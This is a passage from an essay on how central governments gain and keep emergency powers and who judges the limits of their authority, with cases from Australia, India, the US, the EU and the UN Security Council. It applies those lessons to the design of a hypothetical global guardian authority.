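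The arrangement was supposed to end soon after the war. In 1946 the federal government made it permanent, and in 1957 the High Court upheld most of it again, striking out only the rule that taxpayers must pay the federal tax first. No state has taxed income since 1942. Dardanelli and colleagues found that the Australian center first expanded its revenue and then used part of it to constrain the states through conditional grants, so the tax takeover also reduced the states' control over policy.

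Canada made a similar arrangement during the same war, in which the provinces gave up their income taxes in return for federal payments. Quebec brought back a personal income tax in 1954, and today every province has one. The war allowed both central governments to take over income tax, but whether they kept it depended on how strongly the units wanted it back.

### India's emergency and president's rule

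In June 1975 a court found India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, guilty of electoral malpractice. Thirteen days later, on her advice, the president declared a national emergency, citing "internal disturbance". Her government censored the press, detained more than 100,000 people and postponed elections. In 1976 parliament amended the constitution to move subjects including education and forests from the state list to the concurrent list, where Union law normally prevails.

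Gandhi called an election in early 1977 and lost it, and the emergency ended in March. The next parliament made emergencies harder to declare. A 1978 amendment replaced "internal disturbance" with "armed rebellion" as a ground for an emergency, alongside war and external aggression. The cabinet must give its advice in writing. Both houses must approve the emergency within a month, by a majority of all members and two thirds of those voting, and must do so again every six months. The lower house can end it by a simple majority.

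India has not declared a national emergency since 1977. But education is still on the concurrent list, so the states never fully regained control of a subject that matters a great deal for cultural diversity. This is close to what Higgs predicted, that the center gives up much of the power it gained in an emergency but remains somewhat stronger than before.

A separate power, president's rule, lets the center take over a single state when that state's government cannot function according to the constitution. Prime ministers often used it to remove state governments run by their opponents. In 1977 the new government dismissed nine at once, and Gandhi dismissed nine more when she returned to power in 1980.

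S.R. Bommai, the chief minister of Karnataka, lost office this way in 1989 without a chance to prove in the state assembly that he still had a majority. In *S.R. Bommai v. Union of India* (1994), the Supreme Court held that judges may review the center's reasons. It ruled that a vote in the assembly should normally decide whether a government has a majority, that the center may not dissolve the assembly until both houses of parliament have approved, and that a court can restore a wrongly dismissed government. It also upheld the dismissal of three state governments after the destruction of a mosque in 1992, because they had threatened secularism.

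The center imposed president's rule about 100 times before the ruling, or more than twice a year, and has imposed it about once a year since. In 2016 the Court ordered a confidence vote in Uttarakhand, and the dismissed government won and returned to office. The ruling probably explains only part of the decline. From 1989 to 2014 most national governments depended on coalition partners, including regional parties that had good reason to oppose dismissing state governments.

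### Emergencies in the United States

Many constitutions let a head of state take vast powers by declaring an emergency. American presidents get their emergency powers mainly from laws passed by Congress, as Goitein (2025) explains in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*. In 1973 a Senate committee found four outdated emergencies still in effect, including one from the bank failures of 1933, according to Little of History.com.

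Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. As The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* describes it, the act ends each emergency after a year by default and gives Congress a procedure for ending one sooner. But the president can renew an emergency by publishing a notice. Since a 1983 Supreme Court ruling on a different law, the president can also veto a resolution ending an emergency, and Congress needs two thirds of both houses to override the veto. Congress voted twice in 2019 to end an emergency at the Mexican border, and President Trump vetoed both resolutions.

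An expiry rule does little to limit emergency powers if the person who holds them can also extend them. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 emergencies declared since 1979, of which about 47 were clearly still in force in June 2026. The oldest dates from the 1979 Iranian hostage crisis. Another emergency concerning Iran technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal came late, but then continued as before.

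The number of emergencies overstates the growth of central power. Most of them support sanctions against foreign governments or people and take no power directly from the American states. They mainly move power from Congress to the president. This shift still matters to the states, because their voters are represented in Congress and a president can act without Congress.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president regulate foreign trade and property to deal with an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. In 2025 President Trump declared that drug trafficking and trade deficits were such threats and used the act to impose tariffs of at least 10 percent on nearly all imports. Twelve states and several small businesses sued. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 that a power to "regulate" imports does not include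 a power to tax them.

The Court limited what a president can do in an emergency without deciding whether one existed. The government had argued that no court could review that question. In a part of his opinion that only two other justices joined, Chief Justice John Roberts repeated a 1952 warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies".

The administration imposed replacement tariffs under another law within hours of the ruling, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. That law caps tariffs at 15 percent and limits them to 150 days, so the ruling did constrain the administration. But the president renewed the trade-deficit emergency a month after losing the case.

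### Article 122 in the European Union

The European Union's main emergency clause is Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It covers economic difficulties, such as energy shortages, and financial help for a member state in trouble. The Council, where member governments vote, can act on a Commission proposal without involving Parliament, as the European Parliament's *Legal bases in Article 122 TFEU* (2025) explains. Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum for constitutional lawyers, describes how the EU has repeatedly used such powers, first in the pandemic, then in the energy crisis and later for defense.

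In May 2025 the Council used the article to create SAFE, a program of up to €150 billion in loans for buying weapons. The Union borrows the money on the markets and lends it to governments that want it. The war in Ukraine made this urgent, but rebuilding an arms industry takes many years and resembles ordinary industrial policy. Finabel (2026), a research body for European armies, notes that using the treaty's article on industry instead would have given Parliament a vote.

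In August 2025, Parliament asked the Court of Justice to annul the program. Parliament first argues that the conditions for using Article 122 were not met (Council of the European Union, *Case before the Court of justice of the European Union*, 2025). The case was still undecided in May 2026 (Eunews, 2026). By June, officials were discussing a successor program (Euronews, *The path to SAFE II*, 2026).

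An analysis published by PubAffairs Bruxelles predicts that the Court will uphold SAFE. Even if Parliament wins, the loans may survive, because Parliament asked the Court to keep the program's effects in place. Its members were reluctant to disrupt rearmament during a war. In emergencies, courts and parliaments often have to choose between undoing a measure and avoiding disruption, because other people have come to rely on the measure by the time they can object.

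In December 2025 the Council used Article 122 again, to keep about €210 billion of Russian central bank assets frozen. Until then the freeze had depended on sanctions that all 27 governments had to renew every six months, and many feared that Hungary or Slovakia would refuse. The new measure is open-ended, and a large majority adopted it over those two governments' objections. There was a strong case for stopping one government from releasing the money, but the Council did it by using an emergency power to escape an expiry rule that had given each member state a veto.

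### Rules for ending an emergency

The Roman Republic had the most famous design for emergency power. In a crisis, a consul, usually on the Senate's advice, named a dictator for a particular task, such as fighting a war. The dictator could not appoint himself and had to leave office within six months, or sooner if he finished the task. For almost three centuries, until 202 BC, dozens of dictators gave up the office on time.

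The limit worked while the dictator commanded citizen soldiers who wanted to go home and other ambitious aristocrats were waiting for their own turns in office. Sulla revived the dictatorship in 82 BC without a time limit, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. Both had armies loyal to them personally. The long record of obedience is good evidence that a short term works when rivals can enforce it, but little evidence of what a time limit can achieve alone.

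The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a different rule, a "supermajoritarian escalator", in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). The executive could act alone for a week or so while the legislature met. A simple majority could then approve the emergency for two months. Each further two months would need a larger majority, first 60 percent, then 70, then 80. In a legislature of 100 members, 21 could therefore end an emergency after about six months by refusing to renew it.

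South Africa's constitution has a milder version, in which a state of emergency lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, by a simple majority the first time and by 60 percent after that. South Africa has never used this procedure. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government instead declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary law, and a minister kept extending it for two years without a vote in parliament. A strict procedure may therefore lead a government to use a looser one, as happened with the frozen assets.

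Some members of the American Congress want to separate the power to declare an emergency from the power to prolong it. *Congressmen Cohen and Roy Reintroduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act* (Office of Congressman Steve Cohen, 2026) describes a bill that would end emergencies after 30 days unless Congress approved them. When senators proposed a similar rule in 2019, the Congressional Budget Office expected that Congress would still approve most declarations, though there might be fewer or shorter ones (Federation of American Scientists, 2019).

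There is little evidence for any of these rules. India's rules are the most encouraging, because they combine narrow grounds, repeated votes and courts willing to review the center's reasons. But no national emergency has tested the votes, and the decline in president's rule has other explanations too.

### A guardian with a permanent emergency

These rules depend on people being able to tell when an emergency is over. A singleton that exists to prevent catastrophe might never reach that point, because some risks, such as that of an engineered pandemic, will never fall to zero. Its ordinary mandate is already an emergency mandate, so Higgs's fourth stage, the retreat, might never begin.

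A small example is the emergency that President Clinton declared in November 1994 over the spread of weapons of mass destruction, which presidents have renewed ever since. The danger has not passed, so it is hard to say they were wrong. The counterterrorism duties that the United Nations Security Council imposed after September 2001 also have no end date. The American emergency is mostly a basis for export controls and sanctions on foreigners. A world authority with the same mandate would have no foreigners to apply it to, so it would restrict its own subjects.

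Ackerman's escalator could fail in the opposite way. He designed it for the aftermath of a terrorist attack, when fear is high but usually subsides. If a fifth of the units could end a guardian's powers after six months, they might stop its inspections while the danger had not fallen. This would be more likely if the guardian succeeded, because years without a disaster look much the same whether the guardian prevented one or none was coming.

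Founders could reduce both risks by treating permanent and temporary powers differently. The charter could give the guardian a permanent power to inspect certain laboratories and factories, without calling it an emergency power. The guardian would have to declare a specific danger, such as an outbreak of a particular disease, before closing borders or suspending a unit's government. Those powers would expire after perhaps 60 days unless the units voted to renew them, by a larger majority each time, and the guardian could not evade the vote by declaring the same danger again under another name.

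The units would still need laboratories and inspectors of their own to judge whether the outbreak was over. If they had only the guardian's reports, they would probably vote for renewal whenever it asked. The guardian might object that every extra laboratory able to study a dangerous disease is another place from which the disease could escape.

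## Who decides where the center's powers end

Somebody has to decide whether a given measure falls within the center's powers, even if a charter lists those powers and sets expiry dates for the temporary ones. German lawyers use the term Kompetenz-Kompetenz (competence over competence) for an institution's authority to decide how far its own powers reach.

Deciding where the center's powers end can mean judging whether an act stays within existing limits, or changing those limits. Some centers can do both, as Beijing can with Hong Kong's Basic Law. The European Union cannot change its own limits, because a treaty amendment normally needs ratification by every member state. Who may judge whether the Union has stayed within them has been in dispute for more than thirty years.

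A court that judges the limits of the center's powers can end up changing them. If it has the last word and reads a clause too broadly, the center gains a power that nobody voted to give it. EU governments can reverse the Court of Justice's reading of a treaty only by unanimously amending the treaty, so one government that likes the ruling can block the other 26 from reversing it.

### Five possible judges

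Founders have five main options:

- The center's own court can decide for everyone. The law then means the same thing everywhere, but the judges belong to the level whose powers are in question and may favor it.
- Each unit's courts can decide for that unit. They have good reason to notice encroachment, but a law may end up valid in one unit and void in the next. A unit's rulers can also use obedient judges to escape their obligations.
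- A mixed tribunal can seat judges from both levels. It may deadlock, or split according to who appointed whom.
- An outside arbiter can decide, if both sides trust one. It has no force of its own, so either side can stop listening.
- The founders can leave the question open, so that each level claims the last word and neither presses the claim too hard. This fails when one side is confident of winning a fight.

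Canada's outside arbiter was the Privy Council in London, and the provinces had no way to keep it once the federal government wanted to remove it. In 1947 the Privy Council ruled that the federal parliament could end appeals to London without the provinces' consent, and parliament did so in 1949.

### The German court's challenge

The European Union has left the question open, though its institutions and Germany's Federal Constitutional Court would both dispute that. In 1993 the German court allowed the country to ratify the Maastricht Treaty but claimed a right to check whether European institutions stayed within the powers Germany had given them. It said that acts beyond those powers would not be binding in Germany.

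The German Federal Constitutional Court explained its reasoning more fully in *Act Approving the Treaty of Lisbon compatible with the Basic Law* (2009). It held that the Union's authority comes from the separate peoples of the member states, because there is no single European people. If the Union could create new powers for itself (Kompetenz-Kompetenz), Germans would lose part of their right to decide by voting who governs them. The court concluded that the German constitution forbids giving the Union this power.

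The court also said that the states must keep enough room to make their own decisions on matters such as criminal law, the use of force, basic taxing and spending, schools, the media and religion. Both houses of the German parliament would have to approve any use of Article 352, which fills gaps in the Union's powers.

A year later the court made its threat harder to carry out. A German car parts supplier had hired people aged 52 or over on fixed-term contracts, as a German law allowed. The Court of Justice had held in *Mangold* (2005) that the law breached a general principle against age discrimination. The employer argued that the European judges had invented that principle.

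The German Federal Constitutional Court rejected the complaint in the case, known as *Honeywell*. Its test, set out in *The Mangold judgment of the European Court of Justice* (2010), requires a breach to be manifest and to shift power significantly from the states to the Union. The Court of Justice must also have had a chance to rule on the question first. Even a ruling that no accepted legal method could justify would not be enough unless it created or enlarged a power in practice.

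Justice Landau dissented, arguing that any act beyond the Union's powers lacks democratic authority, whether or not it shifts much power. Dardanelli and colleagues found that federal centers mostly grew by small steps, so a court that follows the majority and waits for a large one may never act.

The German court did act in 2020. The European Central Bank (ECB) had bought about €2.1 trillion of public-sector bonds by November 2019 to raise inflation to just under 2 percent. The bank's treaty powers cover monetary policy, while economic policy belongs mainly to the member states. The Court of Justice had upheld the program in 2018 after asking only whether the bank had made a "manifest" error.

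The German Federal Constitutional Court found the EU Court of Justice's reasoning incomprehensible and refused to be bound by it (*ECB decisions on the Public Sector Purchase Programme exceed EU competences*, 2020). The German judges said such lenient review let the European Central Bank gradually expand its own powers. The bank had not shown that it had weighed the benefits of its bond-buying program against the effects on savers, tenants, banks and government borrowing. Unless it did so within three months, Germany's central bank would have to leave the program.

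The judges conceded that European law might stop being uniform if every state could readily review it for itself. But they argued that if no state ever reviewed it, the Union's institutions could in effect amend the treaties by interpreting them.

The Court of Justice answered within days that only it could rule that an EU institution had broken EU law, as European Sources Online's *BVerfG Judgment regarding ECB’s Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP)* records. But the practical conflict soon faded after the ECB released documents on its reasoning and the German government and parliament declared themselves satisfied. The purchases continued, and in April 2021 the German court refused to order anything further.

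The European Commission still began legal proceedings against Germany that June, although, as Verfassungsblog (2021) noted, the dispute about the bonds had already ended. It dropped them in December after Germany made three commitments, described in Giegerich's *All's well that ends well?* (2021). The government affirmed the primacy of EU law, accepted that only the Court of Justice can review the legality of EU acts, and promised to use all the means it had to prevent another such ruling. But those means are limited, because a German government can't give orders to its constitutional judges. Giegerich, who thinks the German court went too far, observes that the court's authority extends only as far as it can persuade the other branches of government.

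Two other national courts had already defied the Court of Justice over smaller matters. In 2012 the Czech Constitutional Court declared a ruling on pensions ultra vires, and in 2016 Denmark's Supreme Court refused to apply the principle from *Mangold* in a dispute between an employer and a former employee. Neither case caused a serious crisis for the Union, partly because their disruptive effects were mostly confined to the country concerned.

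### Poland and the judgment of December 2025

The Polish dispute was about the independence of judges. In 2015 a new parliament led by the Law and Justice party elected three judges to seats on the Constitutional Tribunal that the previous parliament had already filled. The party then changed how Poland appointed and disciplined other judges. The Court of Justice ordered Poland to suspend part of the new disciplinary system and held that Polish courts must be able to review judicial appointments.

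In July 2021 the Tribunal declared such interim orders ultra vires. That October, at the prime minister's request, it held that parts of the EU treaties, as the Court of Justice interpreted them, conflicted with the Polish constitution. Diritti Comparati's *What goes around comes around* points out that the Tribunal, unlike the German court, did not first refer its doubts to the Court of Justice. The German judges had also asked for better reasons, which the ECB could supply. The Tribunal's rulings protected the changes made by the party that had appointed many of its members.

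The Commission sued Poland. A new Polish government took office in December 2023 and stopped defending the Tribunal, but the Court of Justice decided the case on 18 December 2025. It held that a national court may not decide for itself how far the Union's powers reach (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Polish Constitutional Court infringed several fundamental principles of EU law*, 2025).

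The Court reasoned that finding those limits means interpreting EU law, and under the treaties only the EU's courts can do that with binding effect. A national court with doubts may refer a question to the Court of Justice, including one about the Court's own earlier interpretations. But it must accept the answer, because no outside body may review the Court's decisions. Poland also could not cite its constitutional identity to justify ignoring the rule of law, which it had accepted when it joined the Union.

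The Court then held that the Tribunal was not an independent court, because of how Poland had appointed three of its judges and its president. In Verfassungsblog's *Kangaroo Courts and EU Law* (2026), Jakub Jaraczewski and Laurent Pech argue that the judgment should have begun with this finding, since a body that is not a court cannot issue real judgments. They think two thirds of the judgment reads as if it were meant for genuine constitutional courts, above all Germany's. That seems likely, because the ban on outside review applies to independent courts as well as captured ones.

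### Judging one's own limits

Brussels Signal's *Top Polish lawyer warns EU court seizes power over Constitutional Tribunal* (2025) puts the critics' charge bluntly, saying that the Court gave itself "the power to determine the limits of its own authority". The charge has some merit, because the treaties tell the Court to interpret them, but the Court itself read this role as exclusive, even on questions about its own powers.

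Riedl's *National Limits, European Claims* (2025) makes a more careful case for national review. The Union has only the powers that national parliaments transferred to it, so how much they transferred is partly a question of national law. Riedl argues that national courts should normally trust the Court of Justice to enforce the limits of those powers and intervene only when it has failed to do so properly. Riedl, who works for a former German constitutional judge, accuses the Court of treating states strictly and EU institutions leniently. By June 2025 the Court had found only four cases in which EU institutions exceeded their powers, and the minimum wage ruling that November added a partial fifth. Leniency is the more likely explanation for this low count, because the Court has also never annulled a law for breaching subsidiarity, though the count might just mean that legislators avoid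 laws they expect the Court to annul.

The main reply is that if 27 national courts each had the last word, EU states would no longer share a common body of law. Suppose each court independently had a 95 percent chance of upholding a given EU law. The law would survive in all 27 states only about a quarter of the time. Courts watch one another, so the real figure would probably be higher. But even one refusal could give local firms an advantage over competitors that still had to obey the law, and other states might then stop enforcing it too. A contributor to Verfassungsblog's *Ultra vires and constitutional identity control* (2020) shares the worry about European overreach, but agrees that the Union could not survive as an integrated legal space if every top court copied the German one.

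The German court can answer that it has set a very high threshold for finding a breach and has hardly ever found one. That is a good defense of the German court but a weaker defense of national review in general, because judges in other countries don't have to show the same restraint.

Poland's justice minister welcomed the Polish judgment, while Beata Szydło, a former Law and Justice prime minister, called it "usurpation", according to Notes from Poland (2025). The Budapest Times' *The Court of Justice of the European Union has crossed a line* (2025) reported that Hungary's minister for EU affairs, János Bóka, saw it as a challenge to national sovereignty.

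The judgment changed little in Poland at first. Wahl (2026), in *ECJ Reprimands Polish Constitutional Court and Denies its Independence*, found that the Tribunal was still largely in its old form at the start of the year and that the authorities were ignoring its decisions. The government wanted to rebuild it, but the president could veto the necessary laws. Although the Court of Justice could declare that the Tribunal was not a court, only Polish institutions could replace it.

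In June 2026 the dispute reached the European Parliament, where Charlie Weimers, a member of a conservative group, published a draft report criticizing the Court. The report cites the German, Danish, Czech and Polish rulings, among others, and proposes letting national courts submit observations before the Court rules on constitutional identity or the Union's powers. In Verfassungsblog's *The Weimers Report and the Politicisation of Judicial Independence in the EU* (2026), Alberto Alemanno warns that the proposal could give captured courts "a de facto veto".

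A right to be heard is much weaker than a veto, and the Court of Justice might learn something from good constitutional judges. The proposal could exclude captured courts, but someone would have to decide which courts are captured, and the obvious candidate is the Court of Justice itself. The Good Lobby (2026), a campaign group that also opposes the report, noted that almost nobody at a July hearing denied the Court's fundamental role. A committee vote was due in November, and the resolution would not be binding.

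### A court with judges from both levels

The legal scholar Joseph Weiler has tried for decades to find an arbiter that both sides could accept. In the 1990s he proposed a constitutional council for disputes over the European Union's powers. As Höpner (2020) describes it, members of the national constitutional courts would sit on the council, the president of the Court of Justice would chair it, and its decisions would be final.

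After the German ruling of 2020, Weiler and Daniel Sarmiento instead proposed a "Mixed Chamber" inside the Court of Justice. They pointed out in Verfassungsblog (2020) that nobody can appeal the Court's answer to a national court's question, although all judges make mistakes. The chamber would hear such appeals when they concerned the Union's powers. In a paper for the European Parliament, Weiler accepted that the Court of Justice must have the final say, but wanted the chamber's membership and voting rules to give national constitutional concerns real weight. He and Sarmiento returned to the idea in *The Comeback of the Mixed Chamber* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), with a larger Union in mind.

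A mixed tribunal's voting rule can decide which level prevails. If six of its twelve judges come from each level, requiring seven votes to annul a law lets the center's six save any law by voting together, while requiring seven to uphold one lets the units' six defeat any law the same way. A thirteenth judge would break the tie, but whoever appoints that judge would then have great influence over the boundary.

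Judges don't always vote for the level of government they came from, so a mixed tribunal could still be fairer than either side's own court. But its fairness would depend on the independence of the courts that supplied its members. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, for example, would presumably have had a claim to a seat in 2021, when its own independence was in dispute.

### How the United States answered the question

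In 1798 Congress made it a crime to publish false and malicious criticism of the federal government. Thomas Jefferson and James Madison secretly drafted protests, which the legislatures of Kentucky and Virginia adopted. Kentucky argued that letting the federal government judge its own powers would make "its discretion, and not the Constitution, the measure of its powers", and that each state could judge for itself. No other state agreed, and several replied that the question belonged to the federal courts. Jefferson's victory in the 1800 presidential election and the law's expiry the next year removed the immediate cause of the dispute.

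Virginia's highest court refused to obey the U.S. Supreme Court in a land dispute, claiming that federal judges had no authority to review its decisions. In *Martin v. Hunter's Lessee* (1816), the Supreme Court held that it could review state court decisions that involved federal law. Justice Joseph Story reasoned that equally learned judges in different states would interpret the same law differently, so federal law would vary from state to state. Defenders of the EU's Court of Justice now make the same argument about 27 constitutional courts.

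In 1832 South Carolina acted on the states' claim by declaring two federal tariffs void within its borders, a step known as nullification, and barring appeals on the matter to the Supreme Court. Madison denied that the Virginia protest had given a single state such a veto. President Andrew Jackson obtained authority from Congress to collect the tariffs by force. Congress lowered them at the same time, and South Carolina backed down.

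States defied the center to resist slavery as well as to defend it. In the 1850s Wisconsin's highest court freed an editor who had helped a man escape from slavery, and held the federal Fugitive Slave Act unconstitutional. The Supreme Court overruled the Wisconsin court in 1859. A single final judge gives everyone the same law, even if that law is terrible.

By the 1950s the states mostly used their claim to defend segregation. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas, Orval Faubus, used the state's National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a high school in Little Rock. President Eisenhower took control of the Guard and sent in paratroopers. In 1958 the school board asked to postpone integration because of the disorder, but the Supreme Court refused in *Cooper v. Aaron*. All nine justices signed an opinion stating that the Court's reading of the Constitution is supreme law and binds state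 officials. Faubus then closed the city's high schools for a year.

The center's own court therefore won in America, backed by soldiers at the decisive moments. The EU's Court of Justice has no soldiers and depends on national judges to apply EU law every day and on national governments to pay any fines it imposes.

### A boundary tribunal beneath a singleton

Europe has managed without settling who decides where the EU's powers end because the German court and the EU institutions could each hurt the other and both held back. The court could have barred Germany's central bank from the bond purchases. But Germany would have suffered from any damage to the euro, and the Commission could have pursued its case against Germany far enough to seek fines. The ECB gave better reasons for the purchases, the German court accepted the outcome, and neither side gave up its claim to the final say.

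A singleton has no such need to compromise. If the center takes over a province's schools and the province's court declares the takeover void, the center loses little by ignoring the ruling, and the province can't stop it. There could be no outside arbiter, because everyone is inside the center's domain. If an arbiter had enough force to make the center obey, the center would not be supreme and the world would not have a singleton.

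That leaves a tribunal inside the system, with judges from the center, the units or both. Its rulings take effect only if the center obeys them. The center is most likely to obey where it relies on human officials, because they all learn at once from a clear ruling that an order is unlawful, and each can more easily refuse in the hope that others will too. A center that can carry out its orders without human officials can disregard the ruling.

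Founders could still avoid some known weaknesses. They could let the units choose most of the judges, for long terms that neither level can cut short. The capture of Poland's Constitutional Tribunal began with only three seats, which is a warning about appointments. Founders could also require the units' consent for any change to the charter, to keep the power to judge the limits separate from the power to change them. Finally, they could make a disputed measure lapse after a few months unless the tribunal approves it, so that the center bears the burden of delay.

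These rules would help most if the center wants to follow its charter but misjudges where its powers end. Few authorities are good at noticing their own overreach, and judges who answer to the units would have reason to look for it.

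## The United Nations Security Council as a global legislator

The United Nations Security Council is the closest existing institution to a guardian with a narrow mandate and binding authority. It has 15 members, and its decisions bind all 193 UN member states. The founders gave it one main task, keeping the peace, and gave no court the power to annul its decisions. Since 2001 the Council has relied on that task to require every country to adopt particular laws on banking, crime and air travel.

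### The mandate and its trigger

Five members are permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The General Assembly, where every state has a vote, elects the other ten for two years. Most of the Council's power comes from five articles of the Charter, which the United Nations publishes in full:

- Article 24 gives the Council primary responsibility for international peace and security, and requires it to act in line with the UN's purposes and principles.
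- Article 25 commits member states to carry out its decisions.
- Article 39 lets it take the measures below once it finds that a state has committed aggression, that somebody has broken the peace, or that there is a threat to the peace.
- Article 41 lets it order measures short of armed force, such as cutting trade or diplomatic relations.
- Article 42 lets it use armed force if those measures would not be enough.

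The scope of the Council's power depends almost entirely on the words "threat to the peace" in Article 39. The Charter does not define them, and the Council itself decides what counts as such a threat. Article 39 is therefore a purpose clause, closer to "prevent catastrophic risk" than to "prevent weapons of mass destruction".

Article 2(7) of the Charter bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, which would seem to include schools and family law. But the bar does not apply to enforcement measures under Chapter VII, which contains Articles 39 to 42. Once the Council has found a threat, it can therefore use those measures in domestic matters too.

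The voting rule is a more reliable limit. Except on procedure, a decision needs nine votes, and any permanent member can veto it.

### How the mandate grew

In September 1948 members of Lehi, a Zionist militant group, killed the UN's mediator in Jerusalem, Folke Bernadotte. The Charter did not mention compensation claims by the UN, so the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the UN could bring one against a state responsible for such a death. *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949) held that it could, because the UN has powers "by necessary implication" if they are essential to its duties. Judge Green Hackworth, dissenting in part, would have implied powers only from those the Charter expressly grants. The majority derived them from the UN's functions, a much looser standard.

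France and the Soviet Union later refused to pay for peacekeeping forces in Egypt and the Congo. In *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962), the International Court of Justice held that the cost of these forces was a proper UN expense. It said that an action that seems appropriate for one of the UN's purposes is presumed not to be ultra vires. It also recalled that the Charter's drafters had rejected proposals to make the Court its final interpreter, so each organ must, "in the first place at least", determine its own jurisdiction. The Council therefore has something close to Kompetenz-Kompetenz, the power to decide the extent of its own powers, because no other body has that power over it.

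The Cold War kept the Council from making much use of this freedom. Before 1990 it imposed mandatory sanctions on only two governments, the white minority regimes of Rhodesia and South Africa. Over the next few years it found threats to the peace in a famine and civil war in Somalia, in Libya's failure to renounce terrorism, and in the aftermath of a military coup in Haiti. In 2014 it also called the Ebola epidemic in West Africa a threat, though it did not use Chapter VII. Each finding was defensible, but together they show that the Council can call almost any situation a threat to the peace if nine members agree and no permanent member objects.

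In 1993 the Council created the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. One of its first defendants, Duško Tadić, argued that the Council had no power to create it, since Article 41 of the UN Charter mentions trade, post and diplomacy but not courts. The trial judges declined to examine the question. In 1995 the appeal judges decided that they could examine it, and that the Charter does not leave the Council "unbound by law".

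They then found that the Council had acted lawfully. They wrote that a threat to the peace is "more of a political concept" than aggression. They read the measures in Article 41 as examples only, so the Council may choose almost any measure short of force. These judges were reviewing the decision that had created their own jobs, though their conclusion may well be right.

### Duties for every state

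Marschik (2005) points out in *The Security Council as World Legislator?* that until 2001 the Council's new activities always concerned a particular conflict in a particular place. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1373, which was not limited in this way. Aston (2002) notes its finding that "any act of international terrorism" threatens peace, whoever commits it and wherever. The resolution, which has no end date, requires every state to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets, deny them refuge and control its borders.

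Many of the rules on terrorist financing came from a 1999 treaty that only four states had ratified, but now every government had to follow them. The sponsors left out a definition of terrorism because arguing over one would have delayed the vote. Each government therefore used its own definition, and some applied theirs to peaceful opponents.

Costa Rica's delegate observed that the Council had legislated for the rest of the world for the first time. *The Security Council as World Legislature* (Talmon, 2005) reports that in April 2004 the Council's president, the German diplomat Gunter Pleuger, expected it to legislate more and more. The next subject, nuclear proliferation, was already under discussion. The Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan had just confessed to passing nuclear technology to other countries, and existing treaties mainly covered states, not smugglers or terrorists.

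Resolution 1540, adopted later that month, requires every state to outlaw attempts by such groups to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control the relevant materials at home. In the debate before the vote, states objected to the Council making the law, not to the aim of keeping these weapons from terrorists. *"Legislative Power" of the United Nations Security Council* (Wang, 2025) lists nine states that raised the issue: Algeria, Egypt, India, Iran, Mexico, Nepal, Pakistan, South Korea and Switzerland.

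Some states thought it wrong for 15 governments to write rules for everyone without a negotiation. Others resented having five nuclear powers with vetoes impose duties on the rest while doing little about their own disarmament. Many also feared, reasonably, a year after the invasion of Iraq, that a resolution under Chapter VII would become an excuse for another invasion. India said it would not accept outside rules on matters for its own parliament. Switzerland would accept the Council legislating only in exceptional cases of urgent need.

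To win support, the sponsors dropped a reference to interdicting shipments, which China opposed, and added a clause stating that the resolution does not alter the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They also specified that the resolution's definitions apply only to the resolution itself. Britain assured the other members that using force would require a new Council decision. All 15 members then voted in favor, including Algeria and Pakistan. The changes and Britain's assurance dealt quite well with the fear of war and the threat to existing treaties, but they did nothing about the complaint that the Council was the wrong body to make the rule.

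Resolution 2178 of 2014 dealt with people who travel abroad to join terrorist groups, above all the Islamic State. It requires every state to make such travel a serious crime, as well as funding or organizing it. A follow-up resolution in 2017 required states to collect airline passenger records and biometric data. These rules affect far more people than the few who might be terrorists, and they applied in countries whose parliaments had never debated them.

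### Whether this was lawful legislation

Paul Szasz, a former UN legal officer, named the practice in *The Security Council Starts Legislating* (2002). He saw resolution 1373 as a new tool that could do a lot of good if the Council used it prudently, because ordinary treaty-making was too slow. Talmon agreed that the resolution was legislation, since its duties were general and abstract rather than tied to one dispute. He thought the Charter allowed the Council to legislate, but only to keep the peace and only through proportionate rules, which in practice need the support of most states to work.

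Critics such as Björn Elberling considered Council legislation ultra vires, or beyond the Council's legal powers. They read Chapter VII as allowing the Council to police particular crises, not to address dangers that might arise anywhere at any time. José Alvarez added that legislating through the Council bypasses the multilateral treaty, the usual way for states to make law together. Britain avoided the argument in 2004 by denying that resolution 1540 was legislation and calling it a cooperative way of strengthening treaties.

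The case for letting the Council legislate is strongest where one country's refusal could endanger everyone. A treaty on dangerous pathogens protects nobody from a laboratory in a state that never signed it. But the right to refuse treaties is also a state's main protection for its own way of doing things, and a binding Council resolution can quickly remove that right. It seems to me that the critics are right about what the UN Charter says, but that practice supports the defenders, because governments have mostly accepted the Council's legislation. More than a hundred states co-sponsored resolution 2178, though some depend on permanent members for aid or protection.

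Wang takes a position between the two camps and argues that the Council misused a power it does have when it adopted these resolutions, but that they still bind every state. On this view, exceeding the limit of the Council's mandate has no legal consequence.

### Lockerbie and Kadi

In 1988 a bomb destroyed an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. The United States and Britain accused two Libyans and demanded that Libya hand them over. Libya replied that a 1971 treaty on crimes against aircraft let it try them itself, and in March 1992 it asked the International Court of Justice to protect that right. Three days after the hearings ended, the Council ordered Libya to comply and imposed sanctions. Both accusers could vote for the order because the Charter makes parties to a dispute abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement, but not when it acts under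 Chapter VII, as it did here.

The Court rejected Libya's request by 11 votes to 5. It reasoned that duties under the Charter prevail over those under other treaties, and that this appeared to cover the Council's order. The Court left open whether the order was lawful, and the parties settled in 2003 before it could decide.

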